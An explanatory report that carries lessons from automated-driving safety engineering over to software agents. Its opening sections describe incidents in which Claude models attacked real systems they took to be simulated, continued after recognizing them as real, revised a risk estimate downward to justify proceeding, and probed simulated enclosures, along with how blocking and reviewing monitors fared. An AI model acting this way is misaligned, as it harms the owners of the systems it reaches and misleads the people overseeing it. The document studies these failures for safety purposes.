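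Anthropic had published a first account of three of the incidents in July, in which it attributed them mainly to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. It now found that their reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

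The best evidence comes from a run of Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in 27%.

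Part of this gap may exist because the researchers asked the copies directly, as Shin did in the radiology scenarios. But the lack of a direct question can't explain why the model so often gave the wrong answer unprompted. The history in its context was probably a large part of the cause.

A second model, an internal research model, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model took 66% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had taken 31% that way in the original run. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

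An agent can also recognize that it has left the conditions it was built for and still carry on. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with a real system, the share of replays in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still continued toward the real system in about 45%, roughly the same share as before. When a line of output stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated alternative. Of the four steps from an event to a proper response, the model first failed at classifying the evidence and then, once it had classified it better, at acting on it.

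Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged a different condition. It recognized that it was dealing with a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so checking only whether the company was real would not have caught the error. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's systems, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly limited to reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

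A reminder of the limits helped, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the scope of the task was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Stating the domain once at the start of a task that lasts hundreds of steps is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Newer models do better. Anthropic tested several models on tasks that they could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In a separate re-creation of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore doesn't measure how often they would mistake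 a real system for a simulated one.

### Fixed checks, uncertainty estimates and separate monitors

Fixed checks in ordinary code avoid circularity because they don't depend on the agent's interpretation. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A simple program could also have tried to reach an outside address before each exercise and blocked the exercise if it got a response. This check would resemble the rule that an automated driving feature must not engage outside the conditions it was designed for.

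Rule-based checks have done well in tests. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, and Agent-C, which conformed perfectly to its rules on retail and airline tasks. ShieldAgent, from 2025, extracts rules from policy documents and reached 90.1% rule recall. These results concern rules that someone had already written, so they don't show that a fixed check would notice a condition nobody had anticipated.

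An uncertainty estimate could in principle cover such conditions. Suppose an agent estimates a probability p that it has left its domain, that continuing in that case would cause a loss L, and that stopping costs c. It should stop if:

p × L > c

If continuing against a real target would do 100 times as much harm as stopping, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds 1%. In the Mythos 5 record, the researchers asked the model for this probability, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to "1 to 2%" or less. Under the assumption above, the model should have stopped at 5%, or at any revised estimate above 1%. Instead, it changed the estimate to fit its action.

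The pattern extended beyond that exchange. When Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

Researchers can also look for doubt in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about it. Anthropic did this with a tool that turns the activity into short descriptions. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of those (19%) the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up content.

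Monitors separate from the agent evaluate its record. Anthropic applied two existing monitors to three of the incidents. One blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product before they run, and the other reviews records afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions the blocking monitor would have denied | What the reviewing monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
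| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the intrusion |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led the reviewing monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. The monitor was separate from the agent but relied on the agent's account of the situation, so it repeated the agent's mistake. Removing the reasoning solved this, but in the research model's incident it would have left the monitor with little evidence of harm. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. That would catch more cases where an agent has left the conditions it was built for, but it would also raise more false alarms.

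Anthropic suggests a different explanation for the blocking monitor's low rate for the research model: the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. A monitor with the wrong description of the domain will approve actions it should block.

A monitor can also raise an alarm for a reason unrelated to the domain. The company's filters against cyber misuse would have stopped all three runs, but they reacted to the exercise's opening instructions, before the model had done anything, so they would also have stopped a properly isolated exercise. The company's newer monitors reliably catch the behavior in the incidents, but they are designed to detect agents leaving their enclosures, so this result is less informative about other kinds of exit.

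Fixed checks are clearly the best option for conditions that code can read, such as network access, credentials and lists of permitted systems. For other conditions, a promising option is to show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model without the agent's history. The usefulness of this check would depend on how often it raises false alarms, because designers try to make simulations look real. The agent's own estimate of whether it has left the conditions it was built for is useful as a reason to stop, but it should never overrule another check, since the agent is most likely to be wrongly confident in the cases where that check is needed.

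### A minimal risk condition for software

Recognizing a domain exit is only useful if the agent can then reach a safe state. For a car, this is a stable stop, but where and how to stop depends on the circumstances. SAE International says that the choice may be based on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. A car might stop in its lane, move to the shoulder or drive itself back to its depot.

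A harness can stop an agent simply by not calling the model again, but that doesn't stop a job the agent has already started, release a file it has locked or complete a change it has half made. A minimal risk condition for software would be a state in which nothing the agent started is still changing things, other people and programs can use the data safely, and whoever takes over can see what happened.

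Hsu and colleagues require something similar for agents that act without real-time approval. If such an agent can't continue, it must reach a "defined and tested safe state, to the extent possible". The evidence should cover halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, preserving data, undoing changes and recovering fully. They do not specify the safe state for particular tasks.

The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It recognized this and issued a command to abort, which failed because of a mistake in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to complete the task. The internal research model had no such command. When the researchers added one to its instructions and promised no penalty for using it, the model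 gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer addresses from an old database table to a new one. It has to copy the records, switch the company's website to the new table and then delete the old one. The agent is supposed to practice on a test copy, but partway through, it discovers that it is connected to the live database. The safest response depends on how far it has got.

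| State at the time of discovery | Stop at once | Go back | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 records copied, website still uses the old table | Safe, because nothing reads the new table | Unnecessary, and requires deleting live data | Makes more unapproved changes |
| 400,000 records copied, website switched too early | 600,000 customers have no address on the website | Restores most addresses quickly | Restores them slowly and may overwrite recent changes |
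| All records copied, website switched, old table partly deleted | Safe if the copy is correct, and keeps what is left of the old table | Requires a backup | Destroys the remaining originals |

In the first and third cases, the agent should stop and report. It may first have to complete or cancel the batch it is copying, because an open operation can lock records that the website needs, much as a car stopped in a busy lane blocks traffic.

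The second case is harder. Suppose customers place 50 orders a minute and 60% fail for lack of an address, or 30 a minute. If the agent stops and a person takes 40 minutes to respond, 1,200 orders fail, but if the agent switches the website back within two minutes, 60 fail. Perhaps 200 customers have changed their address since the first switch, and those changes exist only in the new table, so the agent should keep that table so that someone can recover them later.

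To switch back, the agent must make another change to a live system it was never meant to work on. SAE International's driving standard allows for this by noting that an automated system may operate temporarily outside its domain while it performs the fallback. A harness that blocked every change after a domain exit would leave the website in its worst state. A better harness would allow a short list of recovery actions that a person approved in advance.

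Preparation can make the choice easier. Some Level 3 features can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves only where the road has a clear shoulder. In software, the developer can often create a safe place to stop before the task begins, for example by making a backup, testing a command that restores the old state and refusing to switch the website until the copy is complete. That last rule would prevent the second case.

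Some cars also have a separate, cruder function that stops them in their lane if the automated system breaks down completely or the user ignores a request to intervene. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as reaching a minimal risk condition. The software counterpart is a time or spending limit, after which the harness ends the session. This works even if the agent is badly confused, but the session ends regardless of whether the migration is in the first state or the second.

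### The Cruise crash

A recovery action can do harm if the system has misclassified what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the company's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the taxi braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. The system wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi had stopped and then dragged the woman 20 feet, causing severe injuries, though she survived.

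The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash at the request of General Motors. It found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After the impact, the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own location (Carrier Management, 2024). Together, these errors led it to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

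Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here it was more dangerous than remaining stationary. The system could have done either, but it chose to pull over based on an incorrect assessment of the collision. The circularity problem extends to the fallback, because a system that has just had an accident or left its domain has to select a safe state when its understanding of the situation is least reliable.

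The migrating agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the website is still using the old table, as in the first case, but the agent acts as if the switch has already happened. If its recovery command restores the old table from this morning's backup, it will erase every address change customers have made since then, whereas stopping would harm nobody.

Once an agent has stopped, it should have to confirm the actual state before it takes any recovery action. In the migration, it could check the website's configuration to see which table is in use. This takes one command and doesn't rely on the agent's memory of what it did. If the state is still unclear, the agent should usually remain stopped, since a person can still choose a different response later. The exception is a state that gets worse by the minute, like the failing orders. For tasks where that could happen, the developer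 should have a person on call before the agent starts.

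## Rare cases and scenario catalogs in driving and in software

The Cruise crash followed an unusual sequence of events, and nobody can list every such sequence in advance. Engineers therefore test an automated system against a scenario catalog, an organized list of situations, and have to show that the catalog covers enough of what the system will encounter.

### From crash records to test scenarios

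A scenario catalog can start from past crashes. A pre-crash typology groups crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) reproduces a 2007 typology of crashes between two light vehicles. The ten most common of its 32 categories account for about 81% of the crashes. The largest category, collisions involving a stopped vehicle ahead, accounts for 20%, while the 16 least common together account for less than 7%.

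The typology is more useful for deciding what to test first than for finding rare cases. People were driving all the vehicles it covers, but an automated vehicle may crash in situations that a person would find easy.

Thorn and colleagues wrote their framework for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. They described an operational design domain for each of three hypothetical features, including a driverless taxi. They then listed the objects and events each feature could meet there and matched the important ones with suitable responses, which produced a list of 19 OEDR behaviors. Most are responses to other road users or the road itself, such as pedestrians, school buses and work zones. One covers what to do when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, and another covers leaving the operational design domain.

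The right response depends on the driving feature as well as the event. If there is debris in the lane, a feature for traffic jams may slow down or stop, while a feature for open highways may also change lanes or steer around it.

A test scenario in this framework combines a maneuver, a set of domain conditions, an OEDR behavior and, in some tests, a failure. For example, a tester might unplug the satellite antenna just before a lane change. Engineers can run the scenario in a simulation, on a closed track or on public roads. Simulations are easy to repeat and vary but may not match reality. Track tests use the real car but take longer to set up. Public roads expose the car to conditions that nobody thought to include, but testers can't reproduce them exactly.

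When a car fails to avoid an obstacle, testers who see only the outcome can't tell which step went wrong. With access to the car's internal data, they can see how far away the obstacle was when the car detected it, whether the car classified it correctly, and how quickly it decided to react. These measurements correspond closely to the steps of noticing, classifying and responding to an event.

### Known and unknown scenarios

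Engineers need a common way to describe scenarios. PEGASUS, a German research project, used a six-layer model so that testers could change one layer while keeping the others fixed. The last column of the table shows what a similar model might look like for software agents.

| Layer | On the road | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Lanes, curves, surface | Operating system, file system |
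| Traffic infrastructure | Signs, barriers | Installed tools, permissions |
| Temporary changes | A construction site | A server outage |
| Movable objects | Cars, pedestrians | Other users, running programs |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, darkness | A slow network |
| Digital information | Map data, traffic messages | Documentation, instruction files |

A later project, VVM (2023), builds on the PEGASUS method to handle the greater complexity of city traffic. It adds an explicit argument that the scenarios cover the operational design domain.

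ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, groups critical scenarios by the part of driving they disturb. Low sun disturbs perception, a car that cuts in is a traffic disturbance, and an icy surface disturbs vehicle control. The same grouping works for software agents. A truncated log disturbs what the agent perceives, a colleague's edit resembles a traffic disturbance, and a command that silently does nothing disturbs control.

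ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems that work as designed, divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios and then improve the system or restrict its use. They can only search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by varying simulations at random or driving on public roads. They can then treat each one they find as a known scenario. Searching can't prove that none remain, so the aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small.

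### One lane change from description to pass criterion

In one of Thorn and colleagues' sample scenarios, a driverless taxi merges into the next lane on a straight, flat city road with a 45 mph limit, in dry weather and daylight. The variants range from an empty lane to one with too little room to merge.

Researchers often call a scenario described in words a functional scenario. It becomes a logical scenario when engineers give each parameter a range. Here the taxi's speed might range from 5 to 15 meters per second, the approaching car might be up to 10 meters per second faster, and the gap between them might be 5 to 60 meters. Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

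A pass criterion has to say when merging is acceptable. Suppose that the approaching driver reacts after t seconds, should not have to brake harder than a, and should end up at least g seconds of travel behind the taxi. If the taxi keeps a constant speed v and the other car is faster by Δv, the smallest acceptable gap is:

d = Δv × t + Δv² / (2a) + v × g

The first term is the distance the car gains on the taxi before its driver reacts, the second is the distance it gains while braking, and the third is the gap that should remain. Let t and g be one second and a be 3 meters per second squared. If the taxi is moving at 15 meters per second and the other car at 20, which is about the speed limit, the taxi needs a gap of about 24 meters, so it may merge if the gap is 30 meters. If the other car is speeding at 25 meters per second, the taxi needs about 42 meters and should wait.

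A taxi that never merged would pass every test where the gap in traffic is small, so the plan also needs tests with large gaps, where waiting counts as a failure.

Engineers must also decide how many concrete scenarios to run. Six parameters with five values each allow 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values from different parameters. Engineers could describe either set as complete coverage, so readers can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing how coverage was defined.

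A test case needs more than a scenario. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives the scope of ISO 34505, which requires each test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results, among other things. Here is how a developer might turn Anuraag Gupta's account of his lost folder into a test case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FILE-017 |
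| Objective | Check that the agent notices a failed command before it moves files |
| Inputs | A request to move 12 files into a new folder |
| Steps | The harness reports that the folder exists without creating it, and the agent continues |
| Platform | A disposable copy of a Windows computer |
| Expected results | All 12 files survive unchanged, and the agent's final message correctly states where they are |

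The developer could then vary the number of files, the command shell and whether an error message appears. As with the merge, the folder command should succeed in some variants, so that an agent that refuses to move anything fails the test.

### The United Nations and Chinese rules of 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The regulations have two versions with shared technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding on the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that signed the agreement behind the template, including the United States, are expected to start a process for adopting all or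 part of it, but may conclude they can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The binding version is not yet in force. The official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

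Both versions apply to systems at Level 3 and above. A manufacturer has to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, mainly through an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. It must also test the system virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on its performance after release. According to a session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The European Union had already supplemented the tests in its rules with manufacturers' evidence about relevant scenarios.

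Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's passages on scenarios. Manufacturers must explain how they find and select scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The scenarios must provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and manufacturers must state the metrics and targets they used to judge coverage. Assessors consider the results from simulation, track and road tests together.

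Foretellix, which sells software for this kind of testing, overstates its case when it says that miles driven are not evidence. Real-world testing is one of the three required kinds, though total mileage would not show which conditions the vehicle had met. The quoted passages also let the manufacturer choose the metric, and that choice can matter more than the percentage achieved, as the 15,625 combinations and the 25 tests show.

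Regulators are still working on the details. Documents summarized by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026 include a British list of requirements that have no matching assessment. Japan proposed a separate discussion of systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, because such a model's behavior is hard to explain or reproduce. The same is true of software agents built on a language model.

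China's rule is more detailed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January that the rule was based on the draft global regulation, with additional provisions. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) cites the industry ministry as saying that the mandatory standard takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests and improve their safety processes throughout the product's life. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

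Some regulators also want a fixed core of tests. France's DGITM (2025) describes current European and UN work as including about ten "essential" scenarios, mostly with set parameters, that every system must undergo whatever its use. A fixed core makes systems easier to compare, but it can't replace a wider search because manufacturers can prepare for the tests in advance.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

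Testing without any failures still leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%.

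Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

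Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 of a software agent's tasks ends in a destructive error, such as deleting a database, takes about 30,000 tasks without one. If one such error occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000. Testing on this scale is feasible, since 100 copies of the agent, at ten minutes per task, would finish 30,000 tasks in 50 hours.

Making the tasks representative is harder. A developer might run 300 different tasks 100 times each and count 30,000 trials. But if an agent's success depends mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1% instead of 0.01%. If none of the 300 tasks involves an outdated state file like Alexey Grigorev's, repeating them won't test how the agent handles one.

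The result also applies only to the version the developer tested. Thorn and colleagues point out that software updates can invalidate earlier results for cars. An agent whose model, tools or instructions change every week would need new trials each week, unless the developer could show that the changes didn't matter.

Counting near misses, which are more common than accidents, is one way to learn from fewer trials. A European Commission presentation summarized by GlobalAutoRegs used a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. An agent's near misses might include destructive commands that the harness blocked. But a near miss is informative only if it has the same causes as the accident, and an agent may confidently delete the wrong database with no earlier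 sign of trouble.

### Whether software allows a catalog

Software changes faster than roads. A website may move its buttons every week, so a test that expects a click at certain coordinates soon stops working. A test that checks whether the server recorded an order will last longer. Functional scenarios such as "the page shows a success message but saves nothing" can therefore remain in a catalog for years, while their concrete versions need regular replacement.

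Agents can also call tools in any order, so the 101 tools in the Gaia2 benchmark allow more than a million sequences of three calls. Most would be pointless, but it is hard to know in advance which are dangerous. Traffic has many combinations too, but physics rules out a large share of them. A car can't appear in a lane without coming from somewhere, whereas a file can change completely between two steps.

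Another difficulty is that agents change the environment they work in. Grigorev's agent replaced the current state file before it deleted the course platform, so the dangerous condition did not exist when the task began. A catalog that specified only starting conditions would have missed it. Developers can partly solve this by saving copies of the environment during long tasks and starting tests from those copies.

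Adversaries are the most serious obstacle. A catalog of prompt injections can be used to check that old attacks no longer work, but because attackers adapt, we can infer little about the next attack from the 3/n bound or a coverage figure.

Language models may also recognize that they are being tested, which a car's driving system normally cannot do. Two newer Claude models did so in a security exercise, correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A scenario catalog could overstate the danger if an agent takes more risks in surroundings it believes are simulated, or understate it if the agent is more careful when it suspects a test.

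Many scenarios are easier to define in software than in driving. Programs and web services report common errors with standard codes, such as 404 for a missing page and 429 for too many requests, and a developer can go through the codes one by one. The codes don't cover silent failures, but a tester can create these deliberately.

A second advantage is that developers can often copy a software environment exactly and rerun it, much as Anthropic replayed parts of its security incidents. Investigators of the Tempe crash could reconstruct the event but could not repeat it under the same conditions. Copying works less well when a task depends on outside services or other people, because the tester then has to imitate them.

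The third advantage is fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. It can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose that a command to create a folder fails silently in one task out of 1,000, and that the developer wants such failures to cause a destructive error in fewer than one task out of 10,000. The overall probability is a product:

P(destructive error from this fault) = P(fault) × P(destructive error, given the fault)

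The agent may therefore destroy data in at most 10% of the tasks in which the fault occurs. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30 trials with the injected fault and no data loss, instead of 30,000 ordinary tasks. The calculation depends on the estimate that the fault occurs in one in 1,000 tasks. It also covers only this fault, so the developer needs to repeat it for each of the others and add up the results.

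Since nobody can inject everything, the developer has to set priorities. Thorn and colleagues use a score for component failures that would also suit agents:

risk priority = occurrence × severity / detectability

In this version, each factor is rated from 0 to 10, and high detectability means the system can easily detect the failure. A missing package might get 8 for occurrence, 2 for severity and 9 for detectability, for a score of 8 × 2 / 9, or about 1.8. A test setup connected to a live database might get 1, 10 and 1, for a score of 10. The ratings are rough judgments, but dividing by detectability is useful because it ranks failures that are hard to detect higher.

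Developers can catalog accidental failures in software, in some ways better than they can in driving. The catalog should list types of events and faults instead of particular screens, and the developer should generate new concrete tests from it for each release. For attacks, a catalog can only be a minimum, and the developer still needs enforced limits on what the agent can do.

### Results from injected faults and reported incidents

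Several of the benchmarks from earlier sections are already fault-injection tests. The browser study by Yin and colleagues is closest to the driving approach because each task has a normal and a disturbed version. Its pass rates imply that the six agents given structured page data kept between 46% and 67% of their normal performance when disturbed. People kept 87% on their first attempt, although they did only a subset of the tasks. If the standard were a competent and careful human, as in the UN regulation, these agents would probably not meet it, though newer ones may come closer.

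Other studies inject different faults. Gaia2 makes tools fail at random, Feng and colleagues removed a subagent's access to a tool, and *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted tool results. The system that Feng and colleagues tested usually recovered when subagents could report problems themselves. In the 2026 study, agents that relied on corrupted results rarely warned the user. These two studies measured different things, but they suggest that agents cope better with a tool that is plainly missing than with one that returns plausible but false results. A catalog of mainly error codes would therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

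A catalog can also improve an agent. In Async-RBench, the benchmark with delayed subagent results, recovery programs written for each event did far better than the best agent, though the programs had advance information about which event would occur. Still, once a developer has identified a common fault, handling it with ordinary code in the harness may be safer than leaving the response to the model.

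Collections of real incidents can supply faults that nobody thought to inject. The AI Incident Database includes Gupta's lost files, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. But these collections are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen than crash records are for driving. The police record many crashes whether or not the drivers want them to, and governments estimate how many miles people drive. Users report only some agent failures, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

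A developer can still use a collection of incidents to estimate how complete a catalog is. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If 40 types have occurred once among 500 incidents, the probability is about 8%. If the estimate falls as the collection grows, the catalog is becoming more complete. The estimate assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, so it doesn't work for attackers who look for gaps, and it could be too low after a major change to the model or its tools. A developer should therefore keep attacks in a separate collection and recalculate the estimate after each major release.

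## Whether agent autonomy levels should depend on who monitors

Tests can show how often an agent misses an event, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for catching what it misses. In driving, the levels defined by SAE International settle this in advance. At Level 2 the driver completes the object and event detection and response (OEDR), and from Level 3 upward the system does. A scale for software agents could work the same way, and the argument for it has four steps:

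1. In driving, who completes OEDR fixes what the human has to do.
2. The same holds for agents, because a user either has to watch an agent or doesn't.
3. The purpose of a scale is to let users know what they have to do.
4. Agent levels should therefore depend on who monitors.

Monitoring is a good candidate for defining autonomy levels because people can neglect it unknowingly more easily than any other duty. A user who didn't know they had to approve certain actions finds out when the first request arrives, but nothing alerts a user who didn't know they had to watch the agent. If the developer of a coding agent expects the user to catch misleading test results, and the user expects the agent to do so, nobody is looking for them.

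But the conclusion could mean either that who monitors should determine one boundary in the scale or that it should determine the whole scale. The driving levels support only the first reading, because OEDR determines one of their five boundaries. The others depend on steering and speed control, the fallback and the operational design domain.

### What OEDR settles in driving

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 fits the argument that autonomy levels should depend on who monitors. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, discusses Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 feature from General Motors. Super Cruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. Another car may cut in, or something may fall off the truck ahead, and the feature does not guarantee a warning. If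 it performed all of the OEDR, the driver would no longer have to watch.

Who completes OEDR determines whether the human has to monitor the environment, but not everything else the human has to do. The system completes OEDR at both Level 3 and Level 4, yet the person in the driver's seat has to stay awake at Level 3 and may sleep at Level 4. Wendling describes a similar difference for remote assistance. A driverless vehicle gets stuck behind a double-parked car and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line. Wendling classifies this as Level 3 if someone in the operations center steers the vehicle past with a joystick, and as Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out. In both cases the vehicle had been handling OEDR until it got stuck.

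The meaning of the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 also depends on the domain. Level 2 systems already perform limited object and event detection and response (OEDR), so the boundary is between limited and complete OEDR, and "complete" means little until we know what the system is supposed to handle. SAE International points out that Level 4 people movers and airport shuttles have existed for decades. Their task is comparatively easy because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder technical problem, even though its level is lower.

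Suppose a shuttle can encounter ten kinds of events and handles all ten, while a Level 2 highway feature handles 190 of the 200 kinds it can encounter. The shuttle's OEDR is complete and the highway feature's is limited, even though the highway feature handles 19 times as many kinds of events.

SAE International calls the system's role "orthogonal" to the conditions in which it performs that role. The levels combine the two only for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must state both, and SAE International calls this combination a usage specification. One example is a Level 3 feature that operates in heavy traffic on designated freeways.

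An agent's level would depend even more on its domain. An agent that can only rename copies of photographs in a disposable folder needs no watching, but the same model may need close watching if the developer gives it access to a company's servers. A developer can therefore make an agent's OEDR complete by shrinking the domain until few events remain. This may be the best way to build an agent that people can leave alone, but the claim that users need not watch a model or product can then be true only for a particular domain.

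The boundary of an agent's domain is also harder to see than that of a driving feature. A driver can tell when the freeway ends, and a Level 3 feature has to request intervention in time. A user who asks the coding agent for a change may not realize that the change affects who can log in to the company's systems.

### Whether a user can keep up

It is trivially true that a user either has a duty to watch an agent or doesn't. But basing autonomy levels on that duty works only if users are able to watch, and if those with no duty to watch have no other important duty. Both conditions hold better for cars than for agents.

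A driver supervising a Level 2 feature sees the same road at the same speed as when driving without it. An agent sets its own pace. Suppose that it takes four actions a minute, and that each action and its result contain 100 words the user ought to read. That is 24,000 words an hour. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 minutes for each hour of the agent's work, without any time to think about whether the actions were right. With three agents, an hour's work takes five hours to read. In general, a user can keep up only if:

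N × a × w ≤ s

N is the number of agents, a is the number of actions each takes per minute, w is the number of words worth reading per action, and s is the user's reading speed in words per minute. Skimming lowers w, but the user may skip an important line.

An agent can often wait for its user to make a decision, whereas a car can't stop in the middle lane to wait for its driver. A harness can hold back a risky action until the user approves it. The user then has to be receptive to requests and judge them well, but doesn't have to monitor anything between them.

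Users can also review the work afterward or undo it. Reviewing isn't monitoring, but if the coding agent works in a private copy of the program, a careful review before anyone merges the changes may protect the company just as well. How useful each kind of oversight is depends on the task:

| Task | Watching live | Approving selected actions | Reviewing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program in a private copy | Adds little | Useful for actions that reach outside the copy | Usually enough, if it happens before merging |
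| Emailing 500 customers | Can stop only the emails not yet sent | Works if the user checks the text and the recipients first | Too late |
| Moving a live database | May be too slow to stop a destructive command | Needed before the switch and before the deletion | Works only with a tested backup |

Users who don't have to watch may therefore have quite different duties from one another. In the first case, a user who thought that not having to watch meant having nothing to do could merge a faulty repair. This problem is smaller in driving, because nobody can undo a crash by reviewing it. So the second premise is false if it means that whether users must watch determines their role.

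### How well people watch and approve

Even when people can keep up, they may not intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable driving automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their responsibilities, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Those who crashed were monitoring visually but apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

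Attention also tends to decline as people get used to a system. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers cars to use for a month. Drivers whose cars could both steer and control speed were more than twice as likely at the end as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only about ten people had that feature, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The safety operator in the Tempe crash is an extreme case of the same problem.

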